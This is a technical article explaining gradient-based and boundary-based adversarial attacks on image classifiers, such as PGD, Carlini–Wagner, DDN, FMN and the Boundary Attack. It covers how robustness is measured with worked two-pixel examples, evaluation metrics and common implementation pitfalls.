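# Boundary-based and gradient-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers

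## What the attacks look for and how success is counted

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) described this effect in deep neural networks, and attacks have since become the usual way to test a classifier's robustness. The smaller the change needed to cause a mistake, the less robust the classifier. Most attacks start at or near the original image and follow gradients away from it until the label changes. A smaller family, often called boundary-based, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. The two families are hard to compare because researchers often designed them for different problems and measured their success in different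 units.

### Margin, boundary and norms

An attack treats a trained classifier as a function that takes a list of pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns one number per class. The predicted class is the one with the largest number. A greyscale digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixel values, and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072. The attack changes the image but not the classifier.

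Write fᵢ(x) for the output for class i on image x, and r for the right class. The margin is then

m(x) = (largest fᵢ(x) among the wrong classes) − fᵣ(x).

A positive margin means the classifier gets the image wrong. Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019) use this test of misclassification in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack*. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) use the same quantity with its sign flipped in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, so a negative value there means misclassification. The decision boundary is the set of images whose margin is exactly zero. For a deep network, it is a curved surface in thousands of dimensions, and a tester can only probe it one image at a time.

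Whether a perturbation counts as small also depends on how its size is measured. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ threshold, gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both. Neither norm tracks human perception closely. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this setting "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but they keep it because it is well defined and because a classifier that fails in it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

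### Two optimisation problems

A minimum-distance attack tries to solve this problem for an original image x:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖, subject to m(x′) > 0.

A fixed-threshold attack takes a threshold ε as given and tries to solve another:

maximise L(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In both, the pixels of x′ must stay between 0 and 1. L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the right class. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. Terms vary between papers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses "optimized" for the perturbations of minimum-norm attacks and "constrained" for those of fixed-budget attacks.

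Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-distance problem in 2013, for a wrong class chosen in advance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did much to popularize the fixed-threshold version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to train networks whose loss stays low for every perturbation in an allowed set, so they fixed the threshold first. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a gradient step to raise the loss and then projects the result back onto the allowed set.

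The loss is an imperfect proxy for misclassification. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the right class a probability of 0.4. The prediction is correct if the other two classes get 0.3 each, but wrong if they get 0.5 and 0.1, and the cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases. A fixed-threshold attack can therefore raise the loss substantially without changing the predicted label. Once the label has changed, nothing in the attack's objective moves the image back toward the original, so the attack only shows whether it succeeded at one threshold.

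An exact solution to the minimum-distance problem would answer that question for all thresholds at once. If the nearest misclassified image lies at distance 0.4, every threshold above 0.4 admits an adversarial example and no threshold below it does. A fixed-threshold attack has to be run repeatedly to find a distance. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) doubles the threshold after each failure and halves it after each success until it has bracketed the smallest threshold that works, then narrows that range by bisection, using ten runs per image in all.

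The example here and in later sections is a classifier for images with two pixels, a and b. The original image is (0, 0). The output is always 2 for the right class and 3a + 4b for the only wrong class, so the margin is 3a + 4b − 2, which is −2 at the original image. The classifier mislabels any image for which 3a + 4b exceeds 2, so the decision boundary is the straight line 3a + 4b = 2.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a closed form for the nearest boundary point of a linear classifier like this one. In ℓ2, the point lies along the weight vector (3, 4), at a distance equal to the size of the margin divided by the length of that vector. That distance is 2/5, or 0.4, which puts the point at (0.24, 0.32). In ℓ∞, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, so the smallest change is 2/7, about 0.286, applied to both pixels. Each point is farther away than the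 other when measured in the other's norm, since (0.24, 0.32) has an ℓ∞ size of 0.32 and (2/7, 2/7) has an ℓ2 size of 0.404. Both points lie on the boundary, where the two classes tie, so an image must move slightly past it to be misclassified. The DeepFool attack therefore enlarges its final perturbation by 2%.

### Why a measured distance is only an upper bound

Suppose an attack on the two-pixel classifier stops at (0.6, 0.1). There 3a + 4b is 2.2, so the image is misclassified, and its ℓ2 distance from the original is about 0.61. The true minimum distance is 0.4, but this result proves only that it is at most 0.61. With any attack on any classifier, finding a misclassified image proves that one exists at that distance, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Any error therefore makes measured distances too high and success rates too low, so the classifier looks more robust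 than it is.

Establishing a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example requires a proof that none exists within that distance, which takes a lot of computation. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used such proofs to measure how far a good attack's distances exceed the true minimum. Checking whether a network has an adversarial example within a given distance is an NP-complete problem, so they trained a small MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based minimum-distance attack, on ten images with nine target classes each, then used a verification program to narrow down the true minimum by bisection. For ℓ∞ distance, the program finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's distances averaged 0.042 and the proved minima averaged 0.038, with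 an average gap per case of about 12%.

That average is reassuring, but it comes from a toy network and covers only the cases the program finished. The attack did much worse on many individual images, where the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what it had found. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. When the researchers began with a small step toward the true nearest example, gradient descent found it. Random first steps did not help much.

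### Where the search starts and what it may use

An attack's starting point matters, and the usual contrast between "boundary-based" and "gradient-based" attacks obscures it. An attack can be both, because "boundary-based" describes where it starts and travels, while "gradient-based" describes what information it gets from the classifier.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they need about the classifier. Some need the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels, while others, including their own Boundary Attack, need only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image, tries random moves toward the original and rejects any after which the image is no longer misclassified. The LogBarrier attack of Finlay and colleagues also starts from a misclassified image, but it uses gradients,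 and a barrier term that grows without limit as the margin falls to zero keeps the image on the misclassified side of the boundary. The 2019 attack by Brendel and colleagues, now known as the Brendel–Bethge attack, uses gradients to follow the boundary toward the original image.

| | Uses gradients | Uses predicted labels only |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts at or near the original image** | PGD | Line search outward in a random direction |
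| **Starts from a misclassified image** | LogBarrier attack, Brendel–Bethge attack | Boundary Attack |

The table includes the line search in the top right cell mostly for completeness. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge mention it as a naive method whose perturbations are orders of magnitude larger than those of serious attacks. The table omits attacks that use the classifier's numerical scores without its gradients, and attacks that build their examples on a substitute model.

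Although PGD and the LogBarrier attack both use gradients, comparing them doesn't cleanly test the effect of the starting point, because they also solve different optimisation problems. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack would be fairer comparisons with LogBarrier because they start from the original image and use gradients, as PGD does, but look for the minimum distance, as LogBarrier does.

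### Counting success

The success rate at a threshold ε is the share of original images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within distance ε. Dong and colleagues also score minimum-distance attacks this way, counting a failure whenever the distance returned exceeds ε.

The success rate depends on which images are counted. Dong and colleagues divide by the number of images that the classifier labels correctly before any attack. Cinà and colleagues divide by the whole test set and count an image that was wrong from the start as a success at distance zero. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack then fools it on 45 of those, the success rate is 50% by the first method and 55% by the second, which includes the 10 images that were already wrong.

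With no threshold at all, any working attack should reach 100%, if only by turning the image into a picture of something else. Carlini and colleagues treat anything less as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly, and they recommend reporting distances for unbounded attacks instead. Three summaries of those distances are common:

- The median distance is the threshold at which half the images fall. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge use a variant, the median of the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of input values, so their scores need converting before anyone sets them beside ordinary distances.
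- The mean distance takes every image into account, and a few very stubborn ones can dominate it.
- The distance needed to fool 90% of images shows how an attack copes with hard cases. Finlay and colleagues report it, and enter "NA" where an attack failed.

The measure of success differs by norm. Brendel et al. (2019) score ℓ∞ attacks by success rate, because PGD takes a threshold as input, and ℓ2 attacks by median distance, because most of them look for the smallest perturbation. They also set each ℓ∞ threshold so that the best attack leaves the classifier about 50% accurate, since attacks are hard to tell apart when nearly all of them succeed or fail. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists such incompatible criteria among the obstacles to comparing attacks across papers.

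Which attack performs better can depend on the measure. In a hypothetical test on ten images, attack A fools the classifier on eight at distance 0.2 but needs a distance of 2.0 for the other two, while attack B fools it on all ten at 0.4.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at ε = 0.3 | 80% | 0% | A |
| Success rate at ε = 0.5 | 80% | 100% | B |
| Median distance | 0.2 | 0.4 | A |
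| Mean distance | 0.56 | 0.4 | B |
| Distance needed to fool 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 | B |

The classifier is the same in every row. Published results contain such reversals, including one in Finlay and colleagues' tables.

All five rows can be computed from a single curve, which plots the share of images still classified correctly against the threshold. The success rate comes from the share at a chosen threshold, while the median and the 90% distance are the thresholds at which the curve reaches a chosen share. The mean distance is the area under the curve, provided that every image starts out correctly classified. Running a minimum-distance attack once per image gives the whole curve, because the tester only has to sort the resulting distances.

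Someone testing a classifier can combine the results of A and B. Each distance is an upper bound on the same unknown minimum, so the tester can keep the smaller one for each image. This gives 0.2 for eight images and 0.4 for two, a mean of 0.24, which is lower than either attack's mean. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on this image-by-image minimum over a large pool of attacks. It also reports that a single threshold is an unreliable basis for ranking classifiers. Moving the ℓ2 threshold away from the customary value on CIFAR-10 shifted 17 defended classifiers by at least five places.

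## Searching outward from the original image

PGD is the most widely used of the attacks that start at or near the original image. Given an original image x and a threshold ε, it works like this:

1. Pick a random starting image within distance ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which takes one forward and one backward pass.
3. Take a step of size α that raises the loss. In the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel moves by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. In the ℓ2 norm, the image moves a distance α along the gradient.
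4. Project the result back inside the threshold. In ℓ∞, any pixel more than ε from its original value returns to that limit. In ℓ2, a perturbation longer than ε shrinks to length ε. Then clip all pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. With restarts, repeat the whole procedure from new random images and count a success if any run finds a misclassified image.

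For ℓ∞, one round of steps 2 to 4 is

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and P is the projection in step 4.

Both kinds of step follow from the same rule. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) write it as choosing, among all steps v of norm at most 1, the one that maximises v · g, where g is the gradient. If the loss were linear near the current image, no other step of that size would raise it more. In ℓ∞, the limit applies to each pixel separately, so every pixel moves by the full amount. The length of the gradient doesn't affect the size of the step in either norm, which is useful because that length can change by several orders of magnitude during a single attack.

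An attack on the two-pixel classifier, whose margin is 3a + 4b − 2, might use an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3, steps of 0.1 and a random start at (0.2, 0), where the margin is −1.4. Raising either pixel raises the loss, so the first step goes to (0.3, 0.1). The second would go to (0.4, 0.2), but the projection returns the first pixel to 0.3. The third reaches (0.3, 0.3), where the margin is 0.1 and the classifier gets the image wrong. Further steps change nothing, because both pixels are at their limit. With a threshold of 0.28, the attack would end at (0.28, 0.28) with a margin of −0.04. No perturbation within that threshold could succeed, because the smallest one that causes an error has an ℓ∞ size of 2/7, or about 0.286.

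PGD is closely related to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single sign step of size ε from the original image. Kurakin and colleagues replaced that step with several smaller ones, clipped to stay within ε of the original. Mądry and colleagues describe this iterated FGSM as essentially PGD. The main difference is PGD's random start, although *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also uses the name PGD for runs that begin at the original image. A single step is enough on a linear classifier, but a network's gradient changes direction as the image changes, and repeated steps can follow it. An MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks was 95.6% accurate under FGSM and 89.3% accurate under their strongest PGD attack.

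### Loss, step size and number of tries

The usual loss, cross-entropy, can rise without changing the predicted label, and its gradient can vanish when the classifier assigns the right class a probability near 1. An attack can instead maximise the margin, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Papers often call this margin the logit difference or the CW loss. Logits are a network's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. The margin still depends on the scale of the logits, so multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the margin by 10 without changing any prediction.

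Croce and Hein remove that dependence by dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest outputs. They call the result the difference of logits ratio. If the right class has an output of 5 and the next two have 4 and 1, the margin is −1 and the ratio is −1/4. With outputs of 50, 40 and 10, the margin is −10 but the ratio is still −1/4. The ratio also favours images on which one wrong class has an output close to the right class's and the others have much lower outputs, which is what a change of label needs. It requires at least three classes, so it can't be used on the two-pixel classifier.

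The step size involves a trade-off. Large steps cross the allowed region quickly but keep overshooting peaks in the loss, while small ones climb the nearest peak, which may be a low one. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops improving, whatever the size. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), leaves the tester only the number of steps to choose. Its step size starts at 2ε, enough to take a pixel from one end of its ℓ∞ range to the other. At checkpoints, which in a 100-step run fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

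- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The highest loss found has not improved since the last checkpoint, and that checkpoint left the step size unchanged.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. Each update combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, a form of momentum.

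Croce and Hein ran both methods with all three losses on 43 classifiers trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The table gives the average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The fixed-step column shows PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD with a fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
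| Ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

On average, replacing cross-entropy gained between four and six points, while replacing the fixed step gained less than two, so the loss mattered more than the step schedule. The margin and the ratio had similar average results, but on individual classifiers the margin was as much as 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better. For ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

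More steps and more restarts both help, at a price. The MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues had an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3, and they attacked it with steps of 0.01:

| Steps per run | Runs | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Longer runs may do better partly because a pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range of 0.6 can't reach the other end in 40 steps of 0.01.

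Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher losses. Croce and Hein's results weaken that argument. On classifiers from Mądry's group, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum did at any of seven fixed step sizes, each run for 1,000 steps. Restarts that share a step size can therefore reach similar losses that are all below the maximum.

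### From a threshold to a distance

Cinà and colleagues get a distance from a fixed-threshold attack by searching over thresholds. The search starts at 1 for ℓ2 and at 1/255 for ℓ∞, doubles or halves the threshold, and then bisects. On the two-pixel classifier in ℓ2, PGD with enough steps gives the following results.

| Run | Threshold | Result | Minimum lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | success | 0 and 1 |
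| 2 | 0.5 | success | 0 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | failure | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 | failure | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4375 | success | 0.375 and 0.4375 |
| 6 | 0.4063 | success | 0.375 and 0.4063 |
| 7 | 0.3906 | failure | 0.3906 and 0.4063 |
| 8 | 0.3984 | failure | 0.3984 and 0.4063 |
| 9 | 0.4023 | success | 0.3984 and 0.4023 |
| 10 | 0.4004 | success | 0.3984 and 0.4004 |

The seven bisections after run 3 leave an interval about 0.002 wide around the true minimum of 0.4.

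The lower end of that interval is reliable only because, on a linear classifier, PGD always finds an adversarial example within the threshold if one exists. On a neural network, a run can fail even when there is one. If run 5 had failed this way, the search would have moved to the interval from 0.4375 to 0.5 and never tried a smaller threshold. Cinà and colleagues limit the resulting error by keeping the closest misclassified image seen at any step of any run.

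The search also has to divide its computing budget among the runs. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, so each of ten runs gets about 100 steps. One software library's version of APGD did badly in their tests because it made five random starts by default, while the original code makes one. The extra starts used up the budget before the search could reach small thresholds.

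### A penalty with a weight to find

A minimum-distance attack avoids these repeated runs but faces a harder problem. As Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, PGD can enforce its distance limit with a simple projection, but no such projection exists onto the set of misclassified images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the requirement with a penalty. In the version of their attack that accepts any wrong class, the problem becomes

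minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(−m(x′), 0).

The penalty falls to zero once the classifier makes a mistake, so only the distance term remains, and it pulls the image back toward the original. The weight c sets the balance between the two terms.

On the two-pixel classifier, when c is below 0.16, the minimum lies at (1.5c, 2c), where the classifier is still right. With c = 0.1, for example, the attack settles at (0.15, 0.2), with a margin of −0.75. For any c of 0.16 or more, the minimum lies at the nearest boundary point, (0.24, 0.32).

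With real networks, c can be too large. The first steps then reduce the penalty by the quickest route and nearly ignore distance, so the search can settle near a distant part of the boundary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but found more distant examples. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. This choice came within 5% of the distance found with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Rony and colleagues found that the best c varied between MNIST images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a ratio of about 65,000, and that classifiers trained on adversarial examples often needed higher values.

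The attack therefore consists of one search inside another. The pseudo-code in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) minimises the objective for one value of c, stores the result if it succeeds and is closer to the original image than any earlier success, then updates c and repeats. The stored result is initially the original image, so if every value of c fails, the attack returns that image at distance zero. A tester who averages distances without checking labels will then count the failure as a success that needed no perturbation.

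Carlini and Wagner keep pixels in range by writing each one as ½(tanh w + 1) and searching over w, which can take any value. Clipping after each step would disturb optimisers that use momentum, and clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck outside the range with no gradient to bring it back. They also compared seven penalty functions. On MNIST with random target classes, cross-entropy gave a mean distance of 4.35 and a margin-based penalty gave 3.47. The cross-entropy gradient was tiny near the original image and grew by a factor of about half a million on the way to the adversarial example, so no single c could balance the two terms along the whole route.

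The Carlini–Wagner attack is slower than PGD. In Rony and colleagues' tests on MNIST, it needed about 54,000 gradient computations, with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. The largest PGD run in the MNIST table above used 2,000.

### Moving the norm limit during the search

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an attack by Rony and colleagues, removes the penalty. DDN starts at the original image with a norm limit of 1. At each step, it computes the gradient of the cross-entropy, scales it to the current step size and adds it to the perturbation. If the current image is misclassified, the limit shrinks by 5%; otherwise it grows by 5%. DDN then rescales the perturbation so that its norm equals the new limit, and clips the pixels. The step size falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, and the attack returns the closest misclassified image it found.

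On the two-pixel classifier, every gradient points along (3, 4), so only the perturbation's length changes. The original image is correctly classified, so the limit first grows to 1.05, well past the boundary. It then shrinks for 18 steps, to 0.417. The next reduction takes it to 0.396, where the image is correctly classified again, so the limit grows to 0.416. Each reduction followed by an increase multiplies the limit by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, which brings the misclassified images 0.25% closer to the original. After 51 steps, the best distance is 0.4007.

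This requires far fewer gradient computations than searching for c. On MNIST, DDN found a mean distance of 1.456 with 100 gradient computations, compared with 1.396 for the Carlini–Wagner attack with 54,000. On CIFAR-10, DDN found slightly smaller perturbations with 100 computations than Carlini–Wagner did with 36,000.

DDN works only in the ℓ2 norm. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) trace this limitation to the rescaling, which makes every perturbation as long as the limit allows and hampers the search in other norms. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) projects instead, as PGD does, so a perturbation already inside the limit keeps its size. FMN also works in ℓ∞ and in two norms that favour changes to few pixels. It maximises the margin instead of cross-entropy.

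Until FMN finds its first misclassified image, it sets the limit to a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, which is the current perturbation size plus the size of the margin divided by the length of its gradient (for ℓ∞, the sum of the gradient's absolute values). At the original image of the two-pixel classifier, the estimate is 0 + 2/5 = 0.4, which is exact because the classifier is linear. On a network, the estimate is rougher, and the limit shrinks or grows as the image crosses the boundary. The percentage by which it changes decays along a cosine curve from 5% or 30% to 0.01%, so the changes get smaller. When the limit shrinks, FMN also keeps it from exceeding the best distance found so far.

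What FMN gives up compared with PGD is focus on one threshold. PGD spends its whole budget at the threshold of interest, while FMN may make only a few steps near it. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, this cost nothing. On two undefended ImageNet networks, with 1,000 forward passes for each attack, they measured these success rates:

| Network and threshold | PGD | FMN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% |
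| VGG-16, ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16, ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 49.0% | 49.0% |

The PGD in this comparison had a fixed step size, tuned on 20 images, so the result doesn't show that FMN would also beat APGD.

FMN's results still depend on how its settings are tuned. On an undefended MNIST classifier, its median ℓ2 distance was 1.41 with settings chosen for each image and 1.61 with the same settings for all images. DDN's distance rose only from 1.46 to 1.47. Mura and colleagues made FMN's loss, optimiser and step schedule interchangeable, and used an automatic search to tune the remaining settings for each classifier. This produced smaller perturbations on the 12 defended classifiers they retested, so the default settings had made these classifiers look more robust than they were.

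All three minimum-distance attacks return images that lie just past the decision boundary. Image files usually store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, and rounding to those levels can undo the misclassification. Carlini and Wagner fix this by adjusting one pixel at a time, while Rony and colleagues round the image at every step of DDN. PGD is less prone to this problem because it keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed.

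### How ordinary failures show in the output

An attack with too few steps usually stops while the loss is still rising. Running the attack for longer tests for this directly. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier from 50.0% to 45.8%, so the 7-step figure had overstated its robustness. A loss that has levelled off may still not be near its maximum, since PGD with a poor step size levels off too early.

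If the step size is too small, perturbations often end well inside the threshold. On the two-pixel classifier, 20 steps of 0.01 from the original image cover an ℓ2 distance of 0.2. PGD would therefore fail at a threshold of 0.5, even though the nearest boundary point is 0.4 away. The output would show a failed image with a perturbation size of 0.2, less than half the threshold.

If the steps are too large, the loss jumps up and down instead of climbing. In ℓ∞, a fixed step of 2ε sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range, so the attack never tries the values in between. APGD also starts with steps of this size but can reduce them later. The remedy for steps that are too large or too small is to try several sizes and see whether the success rate changes.

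Some implementations return the last image of a run instead of the best one. This is especially harmful with DDN or FMN, because the image keeps crossing the boundary. In the two-pixel run of DDN, the image is misclassified at distance 0.4007 after 51 steps, but correctly classified at distance 0.381 after 52. An attack that returned the last image would therefore succeed if stopped after 51 steps and fail if stopped one step later. Its measured success rate would sometimes fall as the number of steps rises. That can't happen if the attack keeps its best image and a longer run continues a shorter one.

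Croce and Hein's published version of APGD treats the image with the highest loss as the best one and returns it. With cross-entropy loss, that image may be correctly classified even if the run also found a misclassified one. Checking the predicted label at every step and saving any misclassified image solves this problem.

An attack that stops at its first success may have moved further from the original image than it needed to. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) shrank perturbations from the DeepFool attack on a CIFAR-10 network and found that many still fooled it at about nine tenths of their size. A line search back toward the original image removes this excess and needs only forward passes.

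However, a line search can't correct a wrong direction. On the two-pixel classifier, the image (0.6, 0.1) is misclassified at an ℓ2 distance of 0.61. Moving it straight back to the boundary reduces the distance to 0.55, still well above 0.4. To check the direction, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use the fact that the perturbation at the nearest boundary point in ℓ2 must be parallel to the gradient of the margin, provided that no pixel is at the end of its range. Here the cosine of the angle between them is 0.72, well below the value of 1 for parallel vectors, so a shorter perturbation exists nearby. A cosine of 1 doesn't rule out a closer adversarial example on another part of the boundary, and finding one may require a different starting point.

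## Moving inward with predicted labels only

An attack that moves inward needs an image that the classifier already gets wrong and a way to tell whether a change keeps it wrong. The predicted label shows whether the image is still misclassified, so these attacks can work without gradients. Their efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries, each of which is one forward pass that reveals only the predicted class.

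### Choosing a starting image

The simplest starting point is noise. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues draws every pixel value at random from its full range, and redraws the whole image if the classifier labels it with the original's class. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 distance from this image to the original is typically about 16 if the original is a uniform mid-grey and about 32 if it is entirely black or white. A successful attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network usually ends at a distance well below 1.

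An attack can start closer to the original image by blending that image with uniform noise and raising the weight of the noise until the label changes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used this method to start every untargeted attack they compared. If the label never changes, the attack has no starting point and fails.

A real image from another class avoids that problem. Targeted attacks usually start this way too, because they must produce one particular wrong class, which the network would rarely assign to noise. In one of Brendel and colleagues' examples, the attack moved a picture of a dalmatian toward a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only a cat, but the network still labeled the image "dalmatian".

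An attacker with a test set can instead start from the nearest test image that the classifier labels differently. Labeling the test set takes one query per image, and the labels can be reused for every original image. The attacker can also start from the output of a different attack, such as a successful run of PGD. The inward search can then only shorten the distance to the original image, but it begins in the part of the boundary that the first attack reached and may stay there.

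The choice of starting point can matter a lot when queries are limited. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same search from different starting points with 500 queries per image. On a vision transformer, the search succeeded on 52.5% of images when it started from Gaussian noise, 62.5% from uniform noise and 76.5% from a real image of another class. With a better search, the rates were 70.5%, 72.0% and 76.0%, so the starting point mattered much less.

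### Bisection and local minima

Many of these attacks first move the starting image straight toward the original until it reaches the decision boundary. They find the boundary by bisection, which checks the predicted label of the image halfway between the misclassified image and the original. If the halfway image is also misclassified, it replaces the misclassified image as one end of the search; otherwise it replaces the original as the other end. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.

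On the two-pixel classifier, the image (1, 0) is misclassified with a margin of 1. Bisection toward (0, 0) tries first-pixel values of 0.5 (correct), 0.75 (misclassified), 0.625 (correct) and 0.6875 (misclassified), and converges to (2/3, 0), which is 0.667 from (0, 0). Starting from (0, 1), it would converge to (0, 0.5), which is 0.5 away. The nearest boundary point is 0.4 away, so neither search finds it.

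Bisection may also miss the nearest boundary crossing on the line it searches. Suppose images on the line are misclassified between 30% and 40% of the way out from the original, and again beyond 70%. The image at 50%, which bisection checks first, is classified correctly, so the search continues farther out and ends at 70% instead of 30%.

On a straight boundary, the starting point has little effect on the final result, because a search along the boundary from either point above leads to (0.24, 0.32). A network's curved boundary can have several local minima, where every small move either lengthens the perturbation or restores the correct label. An inward search tends to settle in a minimum near its starting point. It rejects correctly classified images, so it can't cross a region of them unless a single step jumps over it.

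Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image and reached two different minima at similar distances. They took this as a sign that the starting point matters little. A single image is thin evidence for this, and the attack's random moves, rather than the starting points, may have led the runs to different minima. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted attack from an arbitrary image of the target class may get trapped in a bad local minimum. The remedy is to run the attack from several starting points and keep the closest misclassified image.

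### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack is a random walk that never leaves the misclassified side. One step works like this:

1. Draw a random direction, scale it to a set fraction of the current distance from the original, and add it to the current image.
2. Pull the result back to the current distance from the original, so that the image has moved sideways but no closer. If the classifier now gets it right, discard the move and draw a new direction.
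3. Otherwise, move the image straight toward the original by a second fraction of the distance and check the label again. If the image is still misclassified, keep it. If not, return to the image from before step 1.

Clipping keeps the pixel values in range, but this example ignores pixel limits. The walk on the two-pixel classifier starts at (2/3, 0), where bisection ended. With two pixels, a sideways move is a turn around the original image. A turn of 10 degrees toward the nearest boundary point leads to (0.657, 0.116), where the margin is 0.43, so the image is still misclassified. The attack then tries an inward move of 10%, which reduces the distance to the original image from 0.667 to 0.6. The margin there is 0.19, so the attack keeps the new image. A turn of 10 degrees the other way would have led to (0.657, −0.116), where the margin is −0.49, and the attack would have rejected it without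 trying to move inward.

Three more turns in the good direction, each followed by a 10% inward move, reduce the distance to 0.437. After one more turn, the inward move fails because it would reduce the distance to 0.394, and no image closer than 0.4 is misclassified. The attack has to take smaller inward steps to get closer.

The attack adjusts both step sizes according to how often their moves succeed. The target success rate for the sideways move is about 50%, because about half of all random moves from an image on the boundary stay on the misclassified side if the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the move. If the rate is well below half, the move is too long and the attack shortens it. If the rate is near half or higher, the attack lengthens it. The attack also shortens the inward step when too few inward moves succeed and lengthens it when many do. It has converged when the inward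 step approaches zero.

The walk needs only a yes or no for each image, so it can use almost any definition of success, such as the correct class dropping out of the classifier's top five. It also works on networks with masked gradients, such as those trained with defensive distillation.

The main weakness of the Boundary Attack is that it needs many forward passes. With two pixels, every turn leads directly toward or away from the nearest boundary point, but with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between a random direction and the most useful one is typically only about 0.018, or 1/√3072. The attack also makes almost no use of rejected moves, except to decide whether to change its step sizes. It can take more than a million forward passes to converge on an ImageNet network, although the perturbation becomes hard to see much sooner.

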